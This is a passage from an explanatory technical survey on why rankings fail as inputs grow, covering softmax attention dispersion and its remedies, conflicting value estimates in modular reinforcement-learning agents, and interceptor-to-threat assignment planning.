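The theorem concerns weights, and an answer can still be right when the top item's weight is small. Suppose each value for the 10,000 items in the table carries only its item's class. If all the rivals are at the bottom of the range, their weights add up to about 0.097 per class, give or take 0.003. The top item adds 0.029 to its own class, which is enough for a later layer to identify that class. If the rivals are spread evenly across the range, the top item adds only 0.0006, while the class totals vary by about 0.005 by chance, so a later layer could not reliably identify the class.

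Veličković and colleagues prove that errors must occur once the set is large enough. They compare a set of identical low items with a set of the same size in which one item is higher. Once the higher item's weight is too small for the computer's arithmetic to register, a single-head network produces the same output for both sets and must get one of them wrong. With Gemma 2B's average spread, the proof guarantees an error only beyond tens of thousands of items in a common 16-bit number format, and beyond billions in 32-bit arithmetic. The retrieval network failed at a few hundred items, far fewer than the proof requires.

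Additional layers can delay the failure. Transformers have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so keep the items distinct even after a head has averaged them. Later layers can then widen the spread of scores again. A network could also avoid large comparisons by running a tournament. If each head picked a winner from a group of 16, four rounds would cover 65,536 items. Veličković and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply to heads limited to small groups like this, but warn that a head may still receive more items than it did in training.

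A language model can also work through a list step by step, or pass it to an ordinary program. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, on eight kinds of algorithmic problem, including sorting and finding a median. The model could reason at length but had no tools. It solved all 64 of the problems that had 16 items, and 63 of the 64 that had 64 items. The test was small and used modest input sizes, but it shows that a weakness in one attention head need not make the whole system fail.

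### Lowering the temperature

Lowering the temperature concentrates the weights, but Veličković and colleagues explain that setting it to zero in a trained network can reduce accuracy. A network gets sharp scores by learning large parameters, which encourages overfitting, so in a large set the wrong item may get the top score. At zero temperature, that item gets all the weight.

Their alternative, adaptive temperature, sharpens the weights only as far as seems safe. They collected cases in which the right item did not have the top score and found the temperature that gave it the most weight in each. They then fitted a formula that predicts this temperature from the entropy of the weights. The formula can lower the temperature but never raises it above 1. It requires no retraining, and these were its effects on maximum retrieval, averaged over ten trained networks:

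| Items | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 512 | 70.1% | 72.5% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The gains from adaptive temperature are statistically significant with 64 or more items, but never exceed four percentage points. Veličković and colleagues also added the method to Gemma 2B while fine-tuning it on thirty textbook algorithms, and accuracy improved on nearly all of them. They call the method ad hoc and say their theorem still applies to it.

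The arithmetic suggests why it helps so little. If the top item leads every rival by a margin g, it is sure of at least half the weight only while

g ÷ t ≥ ln(n − 1)

Going from 16 items to 16,384 raises the right-hand side from 2.7 to 9.7, so the temperature would have to fall by a factor of 3.6 even if the margin stayed the same, but the fitted formula lowers it by a factor of about 2.4 at most. The margin also shrinks. The average gap between the two highest of n random priorities is 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384.

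Some methods make sharpness depend directly on the number of items. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes language models' difficulty in finding the right document as the collection grows to softmax dispersion. One remedy it studies, SSMax, multiplies every score by s × ln n, where s is a tuned constant that starts at 0.43. At that starting value, an item that scores g below the top item before scaling gets n^(−0.43g) times the top item's weight. If g is above about 2.3, the combined weight of n such items shrinks as n grows. The theorem no longer applies because the spread of the scaled scores increases with the length of the input.

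Other methods exclude some items entirely. Entmax is a family of functions that resemble softmax but give low-scoring items a weight of exactly zero, and a parameter α controls how readily they do so. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), entmax with α = 4 scored 46.9% in the hardest maximum-retrieval setting reported for it, but raising α to 64, which sharpens the weights further, reduced the score to 28.1%.

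A simpler way to limit the competition is to pass only the k highest-scoring items, or blocks of items, to the softmax. *DashAttention* (2026) confirms that the weights then no longer disperse, because their number is fixed. But the network must still choose which k to pass, and many current systems do this by merging the scores of several heads through another softmax, which the paper proves does disperse. The difficulty is then in selecting the items rather than weighing them, and a later stage cannot recover an item that was not selected.

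### Attention at zero temperature

In a preprint, Mohsenvand takes the opposite approach to adaptive temperature, using zero temperature from the start of training. Mohsenvand argues that dispersion is only one of three failures that appear as inputs grow, and designs a layer with a remedy for each.

To isolate dispersion, Mohsenvand used the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if each attribute, such as colour, is the same on all three or different on all three. A network had to determine whether any two cards on the table completed a set with a card in hand. Mohsenvand fixed the network's parameters by hand so that only the temperature could cause errors. With a temperature tuned for 8 cards, the network began to fail at 48, because the number of competing pairs had grown from 28 to 1,128. With zero temperature, it was correct at every size.

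Setting the temperature to zero cannot fix the second failure, which Mohsenvand calls resolution. In softmax networks that Mohsenvand trained on maximum retrieval, the score rose with priority, but each class also carried a small fixed bonus or penalty of between 1.9 and 6.0 thousandths of the priority range. These offsets hardly matter among 16 items, where the top two priorities differ by about 60 thousandths on average. Among 4,096 items, the average gap is a quarter of a thousandth, so the network often ranks by class instead of priority. At that size, the networks were right on 17.6% of sets, and setting the temperature to zero raised this only to 36.3%, because it removed dispersion but left the ranking errors.

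The remedy is to compare priorities inside the layer instead of scoring each item separately. For every pair of items, the layer receives a yes-or-no value for whether the first outranks the second. A learned test then determines whether to count the first as a rival to the second. The layer picks the item with the fewest counted rivals, and if the test is correct, the top item has none. Because the comparisons are exact, a learned offset cannot reorder two items with close priorities.

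The third failure, carried error, affects networks that run the same layer many times in a loop. Small errors can accumulate if each pass sends real numbers to the next. In one network that learned to trace the order in which a search explores a graph, the right answer scored about 15 points higher than the best wrong answer at familiar depths. Deeper in the search, this margin fell to between −0.6 and 4.4, and the network answered incorrectly whenever it was negative. Mohsenvand's layer instead rebuilds its internal state on every pass, using only the original input and the yes-or-no results so far.

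Yes-or-no tests of this kind normally give a training algorithm no useful slope for adjusting the parameters. Mohsenvand uses the exact yes or no to compute the answer, but substitutes the slope of a smooth curve when adjusting the parameters. After training on sets of 5 to 16 items, the retrieval network was right on at least 99.95% of sets at every size up to 16,384, in each of ten training runs. It erred only on sets whose two highest priorities were identical in the computer's arithmetic.

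To test how much the zero temperature contributes, Mohsenvand trained a network with the same comparisons but a soft count, in which every rival counts by some fraction. It was right on only 42% of sets with 4,096 items. Switching the same trained parameters to zero temperature raised accuracy to at least 99.96% at every size, so the network had learned the right comparisons and the soft count caused the errors. Comparing inside the layer and reading at zero temperature are both necessary here, since either one alone leaves most large sets wrong.

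These results need some caution, partly because the design supplies the comparison of two priorities. That comparison is a large part of the task, so the network had much less to learn than the one it outperformed. Mohsenvand's version of the softmax network also did worse than the original, by up to 18.5 percentage points, so its scores are better evidence about the cause of the failure than about how badly softmax performs. AI systems wrote the code and proofs and drafted the text under Mohsenvand's direction. The code and trained models are public, so others can check them.

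The layer also requires a lot of computation. The full version keeps a state for every pair of items, and on each pass it checks every other item that might link the two. Its computation grows with the cube of the number of items, so ten times as many items require a thousand times as much. The retrieval network needs only the pairs, but 16,384 items still form 268 million ordered pairs, whereas the softmax head computes 16,384 scores.

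Yes-or-no decisions also work better with clean inputs than with noisy ones. In another experiment, an unmodified language model read short family stories and reported who was related to whom, and Mohsenvand's layer chained these reports to work out a more distant relationship. The language model also falsely reported a relationship for 31% of the pairs of people that a story did not link. When the layer treated every report as a yes or no, it was right on 34.6% of test stories, because one false report could affect many conclusions and nothing could outweigh it. Accuracy rose to 56.5% when the layer took into account the model's confidence in each report.

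### When one item takes all the weight

Softmax can also fail by concentrating attention too much. Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, trained small Transformers to judge whether every number in a sequence was positive, using numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The models performed well on sequences much longer than those in training, as long as the numbers stayed in the usual range. But when a sequence contained the value 70, almost all the attention went to that number, and the model answered that every number was positive even when the sequence also contained a negative one.

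The same models could identify whether each number was positive, so they had the information they needed. This failure also counts as prioritization collapse, although a single extreme input caused it. Naim and colleagues call the mechanism saturation. In their models, the values that represent an input grow in proportion to its size, so a huge number can receive a huge score whether or not it matters.

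Saturation and dispersion follow from the same formula. At a temperature of 1, an item that leads each of its n − 1 rivals by g has the weight

1 ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × exp(−g))

Softmax puts nearly all the weight on the top item when its lead g is well above ln(n − 1), and spreads the weight across the items when g is well below it. Naim and colleagues suggest that a lead of about 4 is enough for near-total concentration. That is roughly true for five items, where the leader gets 0.93 of the weight, but among 40 items it gets only 0.58 and would need a lead of 8.3 to reach 0.99.

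Naim and colleagues argue that larger models don't solve the problem, but their evidence is mixed. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, failed on unusually large numbers when it had only a few worked examples in its prompt. After fine-tuning, it handled these numbers but still failed on sequences longer than those it was trained on. This suggests that suitable training can prevent saturation, at least on this task.

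Naim and colleagues tried raising the temperature, the opposite of the remedy for dispersion, to values from 5 to 100. They also tried entmax and several other functions, but none brought a consistent improvement. Their replacement for softmax, Scaled Signed Averaging (SSA), turns a positive score x into (1 + bx)^p and a negative score into 1/(1 + b|x|)^p before computing the weights. The model learns b and p during training. For large scores, the result grows as a power of x instead of exponentially. They report substantial gains on their test tasks, and a small language model trained on web text also predicted text better with SSA than with softmax.

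A gentler function protects less against dispersion. Suppose one item scores 10 and 999 others score 0. Softmax gives the first item 96% of the weight, while SSA with b and p both equal to 1 gives it about 1%. The lower weight helps if the item is irrelevant but is dangerous if it is an emergency such as a cardiac arrest. Training can set b and p to other values, but training only on small sets of items provides no direct evidence of how sharp the function must be on large ones.

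## Agents with competing needs in a changing world

An agent with several needs has to decide which to serve first, and the right order changes as it acts. Eating makes hunger less urgent while thirst slowly grows. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared one large network that handles every need with a set of smaller networks that handle one need each. The smaller networks coped better when one need went far out of its normal range, but part of their advantage may come from how the experiment calculated rewards. A common way of training such networks can also leave an agent waiting forever between food and water.

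### Four needs on a grid

The agent moves one cell at a time on a grid with four resources. Each resource forms a patch that is richest at its centre, and the four centres form a square with sides of ten steps. The agent has an internal level for each resource, much as an animal has a level of water or sugar. At each step, every level rises by the amount of its resource in the new cell and falls by 0.004. The patches never run out. Dulberg and colleagues set a target of 5 for every level, started all four at 0.5, and gave the agent a single life of 30,000 steps to learn.

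While the agent stays at one patch, one level rises and the others fall. If it stays too long, that level exceeds its target. The agent can still satisfy every need. If each patch follows the standard normal density, its centre supplies about 0.16 per step, or 40 times the depletion. Meeting four needs would then take about a tenth of the agent's steps, leaving plenty of time to walk between patches.

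Both designs receive the resource levels on the nine nearest squares and all four internal levels. Both learn Q-values, which estimate the future reward that follows from each action. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. The two designs have the same total number of parameters, about 1.09 million, but they learn from different rewards. If d is the distance of a level from its target, the single network's reward is the fall, from one step to the next, in

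D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

This formula strongly favours the worst need. Suppose one level is 4 away from its target, another is 1 away, and the rest are on target. Moving the first level one unit closer gives a reward of about 7.0, but moving the second one unit closer gives 0.03. In the modular agent, each small network, or module, is rewarded for a fall in its own d². The same two improvements give rewards of 7 and 1, so the modular agent also favours the worst need, but much less strongly.

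### Adding up the modules' values

The modular agent has one body, so it must combine four sets of Q-values into one move. It adds the modules' values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum, except when it occasionally moves at random. The invented example below uses two needs.

| Action | Food module | Water module | Sum | Sum if the water values triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
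| Go to the food | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Go to the water | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Go to a square with some of both | 3.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 9.5 |

The agent goes to the mixed square, although neither module ranks it first. If each module reported only its top-ranked action, the agent could not find this compromise. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars list having modules supply values for every action as an improvement on having them only recommend actions. The sum also reflects urgency. When thirst triples the water values, the agent goes to the water without a separate rule of precedence.

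The sum works only if the modules' values are on a comparable scale. If a programming error multiplied the food module's values by 100, the agent would almost always go to the food. Dulberg and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all four needs the same target, starting level and reward formula. They suggest that a more complex arbitrator, such as another RL agent that changes the weight of each need, might do better than a plain sum.

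### What happened when one need went out of range

In the first tests, the single network brought the levels close to every target that Dulberg and colleagues tried. They then tuned it and chose a discount factor of 0.5 for both designs because that value gave the single network its best results.

The designs differed in how much random exploration they needed. Both started by moving entirely at random and reduced the share of random moves to 1%. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this phase from 1 step to 10,000. The single network improved as the phase grew longer, but the modular agent with a one-step phase did as well as or better than the best single networks. They attribute this to the modules exploring for one another. When hunger drives the agent to a food patch, the water module learns how useful those squares are for thirst, even though it would not have chosen to visit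 them.

Halfway through the agent's life, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one level at 20, a value the networks had never encountered. The agent could not change this level, so the right response was to ignore it and look after the other three. Across 50 runs of each design, the modular agents kept those three levels steady, while in the single-network agents the levels drifted and showed no clear recovery.

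This looks like prioritization collapse, since the modular agents show that the three remaining needs could still be met. But the reward formula may explain part of the difference. The fixed level is 15 away from its target and adds 15⁴, or 50,625, under the square root. Bringing another level from 1 away to exactly on target used to earn a reward of 1 if the other levels were on target. With one level fixed at 20, it earns

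√50,626 − √50,625 ≈ 0.002

The same improvement still earns a module a reward of 1. The single network's best policy is still to look after the other three needs, but its reward for doing so has become about 450 times smaller and could easily be smaller than its estimation errors. Training a single network on the sum of the four module rewards would show how much of the failure came from the reward formula and how much from the network.

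Every module received all four levels, including the one fixed at 20, so a narrower set of inputs cannot explain why the modules for the other needs were less affected by it. The undisturbed rewards are one possible explanation.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), the fuller version of the study, found that modular agents coped well with changing conditions in simulations across a variety of environments, and that their performance held up as the number of conflicting needs increased. It attributes both results to the exploration that the modules provide for one another and to a more efficient internal representation. The second result bears most directly on prioritization collapse, because a growing number of needs is one of its possible causes.

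Dividing a network into modules may also help when there is only one goal. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, agents had to navigate when their movements were scaled up three to four times or when something pushed them off course. Agents with less specialised modules had less accurate internal estimates and performed worse than the fully modular agent. The modules in this study divide up the work of navigating rather than a set of needs, so the result supports specialisation in general more than the summing of values.

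### How selfish modules can leave an agent waiting

Russell and Zimdars also identified a flaw in how modules often learn their values. In Q-learning, the standard method, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best next action. For each module, the best next action is the one that best serves its own need. The module therefore calculates values as if it controlled every later choice, although it shares control with the others.

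*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) uses a small example to show what can go wrong. An agent stands between food and water. It can take one of them, which ends the episode, or wait for a step. Food is worth 1, water is worth 3, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Action | Food module | Water module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the food | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Take the water | 0 | 3 | 3 |
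| Wait | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

The food module gives waiting a value of 0.9, a value that assumes the agent will take the food next, while the water module gives it 2.7 on the assumption that the agent will take the water next. The agent can't do both next, but the sum counts both rewards. The agent therefore waits, and because the values are the same on every step, it keeps waiting and never earns anything, although water is clearly the better choice.

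Laroche and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, the donkey of the old paradox that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it cannot choose. The comparison has limits, since the agent's options need not be equally good, and adding some randomness to its choices does not remove the error. Waiting wins in this example whenever

γ > largest reward ÷ sum of all rewards

With n equally valuable needs, the right-hand side is 1/n. Two needs cause endless waiting if γ is above 0.5, and ten needs do so if it is above 0.1. Adding needs makes the error more likely because each one adds another reward that the agent could not collect along with the others. Endless waiting is a clear case of prioritization collapse, because the agent has enough information and the correct goals but still ranks the worst action first.

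The agent can get stuck even when taking one thing doesn't rule out the rest. In another example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent in a maze has a wall to the south and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. A step towards one fruit is a step away from the other two. The modules' values add up to γ + 2γ³ for such a step and 3γ² for walking into the wall, which leaves the agent where it is. With γ at 0.9, these sums are 2.36 and 2.43, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely. The best possible route collects the fruits after 2, 6 and 10 steps and is worth only 1.88. Both sums are therefore too high, but the error is larger for walking into the wall.

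A lower discount factor (γ) helps because a delay then reduces the value of a reward more. Laroche and colleagues prove that an agent cannot get stuck in this way if it can undo every move, never receives a negative reward, and has a γ of at most 1 ÷ (number of actions − 1). With four actions, the limit is one third. They also prove that agents cannot get stuck if no action is worse for any module than losing a turn. Some scheduling problems meet this condition. A dispatcher with one free ambulance and two patients, one to the north and one to the south, does not, because sending the ambulance north leaves the southern patient worse off than a short delay would.

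This matters for the Princeton experiment because Dulberg and colleagues trained their modules in the selfish way. Their γ of 0.5 gives an exact tie in the fruit example, and would in the two-need example too if food and water were equally valuable. They chose this setting to suit the single network, but it may therefore have protected the modular agent as well. However, with γ at 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for only about a thousandth of its value. An agent that has to plan further ahead needs a higher γ, which makes this flaw more dangerous.

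### Learning from the action the agent will take

Russell and Zimdars repair the flaw by changing what each module learns. They replace Q-learning with Sarsa, a method that uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes:

Q-learning: value = reward + γ × value of the module's best next action

Sarsa: value = reward + γ × value of the agent's actual next action

Suppose the agent in the food-and-water example would take the water after waiting one step. The water module then values waiting at 2.7, and the food module values it at 0 because the agent will not take the food. Waiting is therefore worth 2.7 in total, less than the 3 for taking the water now. If the agent has kept waiting, both modules learn that waiting is worth nothing, so the agent moves. Russell and Zimdars report that the agent as a whole reaches an optimal policy if every module learns with Sarsa.

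The guarantee weakens when each module receives only part of the observation, which is often the reason to use modules. Laroche and colleagues test their methods in Pac-Boy, a game with only 76 maze positions but about 10²⁸ possible states, since every combination of fruits and ghosts is a different state. A module that tracks a single fruit has far less to learn, but it can't predict the agent's next move if that move depends on fruits it doesn't observe.

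Laroche and colleagues propose a variant called empathic planning, in which each module values the choices that the combined agent would make. It reaches the best overall policy if all modules receive the full state. With partial information it has no such guarantee, but in Pac-Boy it scored well and tolerated noise. Selfish modules got stuck when γ was high, and when it was low they scored well but became very unstable once the researchers added noise.

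Another option is to have each module assume that all later moves will be random. This removes the stalemate because the modules all make the same assumption about the future. Laroche and colleagues note that a system that split the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man into hundreds of small tasks used this method successfully. But it makes an agent too cautious around danger. Suppose eating a fruit earns 1 point, touching a ghost loses 10, and one of the four moves available after eating the fruit leads into a ghost. With γ at 0.9, the expected loss from a random next move is 0.9 × 10 ÷ 4, or 2.25 points, so the agent leaves the fruit alone, even though it could eat it and then move away from the ghost. In Pac-Boy, agents of this kind failed to gather fruit efficiently near the ghosts.

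### Why one network can struggle with several needs

Modules have these problems because they learn separately. A single network also has problems, because it uses shared parameters to meet different needs. In ray interference, learning to meet one need makes the agent worse at meeting another, and the agent then takes a long time to recover.

A small model shows the mechanism. Suppose an agent must learn to turn left when hungry and right when thirsty. Let p be the probability that it turns left when hungry, and q the probability that it turns right when thirsty. Each depends on a parameter of its own and on a shared preference for turning left, which raises p and lowers q. If the agent adjusts all three parameters in the direction that most increases its expected reward, the log-odds of q, which rise and fall with q, change at a rate proportional to

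2q(1 − q) − p(1 − p)

Suppose p starts at 0.6 and q at 0.05. The rate is then −0.145, so the agent gets worse at finding water while it gets better at finding food. It rarely turns right when thirsty, so it has few chances to learn that this is correct, and its frequent successes with food strengthen the shared preference for turning left. If p later reaches 0.98 and q has fallen to 0.03, the rate becomes positive again, but q grows about a hundred times more slowly than it would from 0.5. Someone watching the total reward would see a plateau and might conclude that training had finished.

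Separate networks have no shared preference. The rate becomes q(1 − q), which is never negative, so learning about food can't undo what the agent has learned about water. Learning can still be slow if the agent rarely finds water.

Ray interference is most dangerous when an agent learns only from its latest behaviour. It is probably not the main reason for the single network's trouble in the Princeton experiment, because both designs stored up to 30,000 steps of experience, enough for the agent's whole life, and kept learning from samples of it. Experience of a neglected need therefore remained available for training.

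A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn from new data, after long training on data that keep shifting. One cause involves rectified linear units, common building blocks that Dulberg and colleagues used. Such a unit outputs zero whenever its combined input is negative, and training then doesn't adjust the weights that feed it. If a change in the data makes the input negative for every observation, the unit usually keeps outputting zero, and the network has fewer working units to learn the new task.

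The network's internal representations can also become too similar, which researchers call representation collapse. If the network represents an urgent need and a trivial one in nearly the same way, its later layers cannot rank them correctly, even though the two needs still differ in the observation.

Representation collapse can also stop a safeguard in proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm, from working. PPO tries to keep each update small by ignoring an example once the probability of its action has moved by more than a set amount, often 20%, in the direction that the example would move it. This limits the example's own effect, but not the effect of other examples on the same parameters. Suppose the network represents situations A and B with the same pattern, five times stronger in B, and an action has a probability of 0.5 in both. An update that raises the probability in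 A to 0.6, the permitted 20%, also raises it in B to about 0.88, a change of 77%. If the two representations were unrelated, the update for A would not have changed the probability in B.

Training a fresh network of the same size on the current task could help show whether such a failure is prioritization collapse. If the fresh network learns to rank the needs correctly and the old one cannot, the task was solvable and the old network's training history is the likely cause.

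The drawback of starting afresh is that the new network loses everything the old one had learned. Researchers aim to balance plasticity with stability, which is the ability to retain earlier lessons. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) presents ensembles as a promising approach. An ensemble keeps several policies or value networks and activates or weights them as conditions require, so that some can adapt while others preserve older knowledge. One such method, bootstrapped DQN, trains several value functions on different random samples of the agent's experience, which reduces interference between tasks. But Laroche and colleagues point out that, unlike a modular agent, bootstrapped DQN does not divide a task into smaller pieces. Its networks all estimate the value of the same overall task.

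### Cues that agree in training and conflict later

An agent can keep its ability to learn and still rank things wrongly because two cues always occurred together in training, so it couldn't learn which one mattered. Suppose the ambulance program learns from calls in which the most serious emergencies always come with the loudest callers. Ranking by the described symptoms and ranking by loudness would both earn full reward. The two rules would give different rankings only in a case like a calm caller reporting a stroke while someone else shouts about a sprained ankle.

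More training on the same kind of calls would not settle the matter. Take a simple program that scores each call as

score = a × symptoms + b × loudness

and suppose that in every training call the loudness figure is exactly k times the symptom figure. Any a and b with a + kb = 1 then reproduce the correct scores perfectly. Ordinary gradient training that starts with both weights at zero will settle on one particular pair:

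a = 1 ÷ (1 + k²), b = k ÷ (1 + k²)

If k is 3, then a is 0.1 and b is 0.3. The loudness cue then makes up 90% of each training score because its numbers are larger. When the cues no longer match, a severe emergency with a silent caller (symptoms 1, loudness 0) scores 0.1, while a trivial complaint from a shouting caller (symptoms 0, loudness 3) scores 0.9.

Unlike the agent in the reinforcement-learning experiments, which struggled to find a useful signal among distractors, this program has found a signal that worked perfectly in training. It still ranks calls by much the same rule, so its failure is closer to a wrong goal than to prioritization collapse. The remedy is to train on calls in which the cues disagree. In this simple model, one kind of disagreement is enough to identify the correct weights, a = 1 and b = 0, if training continues long enough. A large network has many more possible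 cues, and its designers may not know which have always agreed.

Separate modules would not fix this by themselves. If a module for stroke patients learned only from loud callers, it could make the same mistake, and adding its values to those of other modules would carry the mistake into the final choice.

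## Assigning limited defences to many threats

In the weapon-target assignment problem, a defender has a limited number of interceptors and must choose which incoming threats to use them on. Operations researchers have studied the problem since the 1950s and have defined the best plan exactly, so it is possible to tell whether a planner went wrong in its estimates of the threats or in the plan it built from them. Most of the publicly reported errors in US military tests were in the estimates. Software misidentified missiles in one test and overlooked the weather in another. The published results provide much less information about whether systems still rank threats by importance as the number of threats grows.

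### Three interceptors and a decoy

Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, give the usual objective. Each threat has a value, which in a defensive setting is the damage it would do if it got through. Each interceptor has some probability of stopping it. If interceptors succeed or fail independently, the aim is to minimise

expected damage = sum over threats of (value × probability that every assigned interceptor misses)

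A threat with no interceptor contributes its full value. The paper also adds a cost for each weapon used, which the invented example below leaves out.

Suppose a defender has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 probability of success, and faces threats worth 10, 6 and 5. The last column gives the damage if the first threat is a harmless decoy.

| Interceptors on the threats worth 10, 6 and 5 | Expected damage | Expected damage if the first is harmless |
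|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 6.30 | 3.30 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 7.70 | 6.80 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 11.27 | 11.00 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 12.04 | 2.04 |

Sending one interceptor at each threat is best if the threats' values are right. The first interceptor sent at the most valuable threat prevents 7 points of expected damage. A second would prevent only 2.1 more, but could prevent 4.2 or 3.5 if sent at a different threat. A planner therefore has to rank the possible uses of its next interceptor again after every assignment.

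If the first threat is harmless, the same plan leaves 3.3, while assigning two interceptors to the second threat and one to the third would leave 2.04. The extra 1.26 comes from valuing the first threat at 10. The assignment algorithm found the best plan for that value, so a better algorithm would have produced the same plan.

Assigning the wrong value counts as prioritization collapse if the sensor data exposed the decoy but the system overlooked the evidence because it had too many objects to assess. In that case, the system could have produced a better ranking from the data it had. If no sensor could have exposed the decoy, the defender lacked information, and the error does not count as collapse.

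A planner trained by reinforcement learning may have no explicit list of values to inspect. Its reward function serves the same purpose. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Xu and colleagues warn that reward functions can change behaviour drastically and unexpectedly. They advise designers to take care that the reward captures both risk and intent.

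### Why the best plan is hard to find

If all the interceptors differ and each could go to any threat, ten interceptors and ten threats allow 10 billion plans, and twenty of each allow about 10²⁶. Weapon-target assignment is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that always finds the best plan without the computing time becoming impractically long as the problem grows. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The number of plans alone doesn't make the problem hard, since a list of twenty names has more than 10¹⁸ possible orders and any computer can sort it almost instantly.

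Some versions of the assignment problem are easy to solve. If every interceptor has the same chance of stopping a given threat, a planner can assign interceptors one at a time, always choosing the use that prevents the most damage. This greedy method is optimal because each further interceptor on the same threat prevents less damage than the one before. If each threat gets exactly one interceptor, the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, finds the best pairing in time that grows with the cube of the number of threats. The problem is hard when interceptors differ and several may go to the same threat.

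Differences between interceptors are enough to mislead the greedy method. In another invented case, two threats are each worth 10, and the interceptors have these chances of success:

| | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Interceptor 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The greedy method first sends interceptor 1 at threat A, which prevents 9 points of damage. Interceptor 2 can then prevent at most 1 point, and the expected damage is 10. Swapping the two interceptors would have reduced the expected damage to 3.5. The planner knew every value and probability, so the extra 6.5 points come entirely from the ranking. A person could spot the swap in a table this small, but not in one with hundreds of entries.

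Mammadov and colleagues explain that exact methods guarantee the best plan but take too long on large problems, while greedy methods are fast and usually come close. Their algorithm is designed for cases where the weapons may sit on many platforms with no central computer. Each platform detects only some of the targets and has data only on its own weapons. It bids on a target based on how much its weapon would add to what other platforms have already assigned, and the platforms exchange bids until they agree. In their simulations, the algorithm produced better plans with less communication than two earlier distributed methods.

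The platforms in this design share each target's identity and value but not the details of their own weapons. An error in one platform's weapon details produces one bad bid, whereas an error in a target's shared value would presumably distort the bids of every platform that can reach that target.

### Several rounds and several goals

In the static version of the problem, the defender assigns all its defences at once, while in the dynamic version it acts in rounds and learns between them which threats remain. Suppose two threats are approaching and the defender has four interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of stopping its target. If it sends two at each threat, the chance that at least one threat gets through is 17%. If it has time to send one at each, see the results, and send the other two at whatever is left, the chance falls to 8%, because it doesn't use the second pair on threats that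 are already gone.

The price is a harder calculation, since the first round should take account of everything that might happen later. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, study a version in which the defender has a fixed number of interceptors per round. Their threats differ in how hard they are to stop but not in value. They compare three goals:

- clearing all the threats in the fewest rounds on average;
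- having the best chance of clearing all of them by a deadline;
- making as many interceptors as possible count before the deadline, which means not wasting them on threats that others have already stopped.

These goals can recommend different plans for the same situation. Suppose one round remains and the defender has five interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of stopping an easy threat and a 0.1 chance of stopping a hard one. Sending two at the easy threat and three at the hard one gives the best chance of stopping both, 24.7%. Sending one and four wastes the fewest interceptors, because a second interceptor at the easy threat is usually unnecessary. This reduces the average number wasted from 1.0 to 0.6, but slightly lowers the chance of stopping both threats, to 24.1%. Each plan is right for its goal, so an observer who doesn't know the goal can't tell whether the ranking has failed.

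Chen and colleagues recommend one greedy rule for the first two goals and another for the third. They also prove that, with two threats, a later deadline makes it better to concentrate the first round on the harder threat. This holds for both goals that have a deadline.

Their most surprising result concerns a rule that spreads the interceptors evenly over the remaining threats, without ranking them or considering their difficulty. This rule is optimal for all three goals if the threats are equally hard, or if the defender has only two interceptors per round. If the number of interceptors per round grows at least in proportion to the number of threats, the rule needs at most a fixed number of extra rounds, on average, to clear them. Chen and colleagues consider it a sensible choice when nobody knows how difficult each threat is.

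So a system that lost its ranking by difficulty might lose little performance, provided it had enough interceptors. Differences in value can matter far more when interceptors are scarce. Suppose there are 30 threats, three worth 10 points each and the rest worth 1, and each interceptor has the usual 0.7 chance of success. A defender with 30 interceptors who sends one at each threat prevents 39.9 points of damage in a single round, compared with 44.1 for the best plan. With only three interceptors, picking targets at random prevents 4.0 points on average, compared with 21 for the best plan. Ignoring value therefore loses about a tenth of the achievable protection with 30 interceptors and about four fifths with three.

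### Learned planners

*Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024) uses RAND's simulation software to compare AI methods with conventional optimization for planning a route for a group of aircraft through defended airspace. It found mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning is fragile in a changing conflict. In many of the earlier experiments, reinforcement learning did badly once researchers added distractors.

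The AI methods typically did worse than conventional optimization. Scholl and colleagues do not find this surprising, since conventional optimization is designed for well-posed problems. But its solution applies only to the static problem it was given, and the AI methods could be more robust when the environment changed, for example when a new threat appeared on the route. This counts against any simple claim that reinforcement learning is more brittle than conventional methods.

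Part of the advantage is speed. Scholl and colleagues suggest that a trained policy could supply a new flight plan in seconds instead of minutes, and that operators could use the time saved to work out a better plan by their usual methods. This resembles the fast reflex policy that supplied moves in the arcade games while a slower search was running. An optimizer that solved the changed problem just as fast might remove much of the advantage. The finding also concerns routes, not the assignment of interceptors, and a policy that copes with new threats in a simulator could still fail under conditions the simulator never produced.

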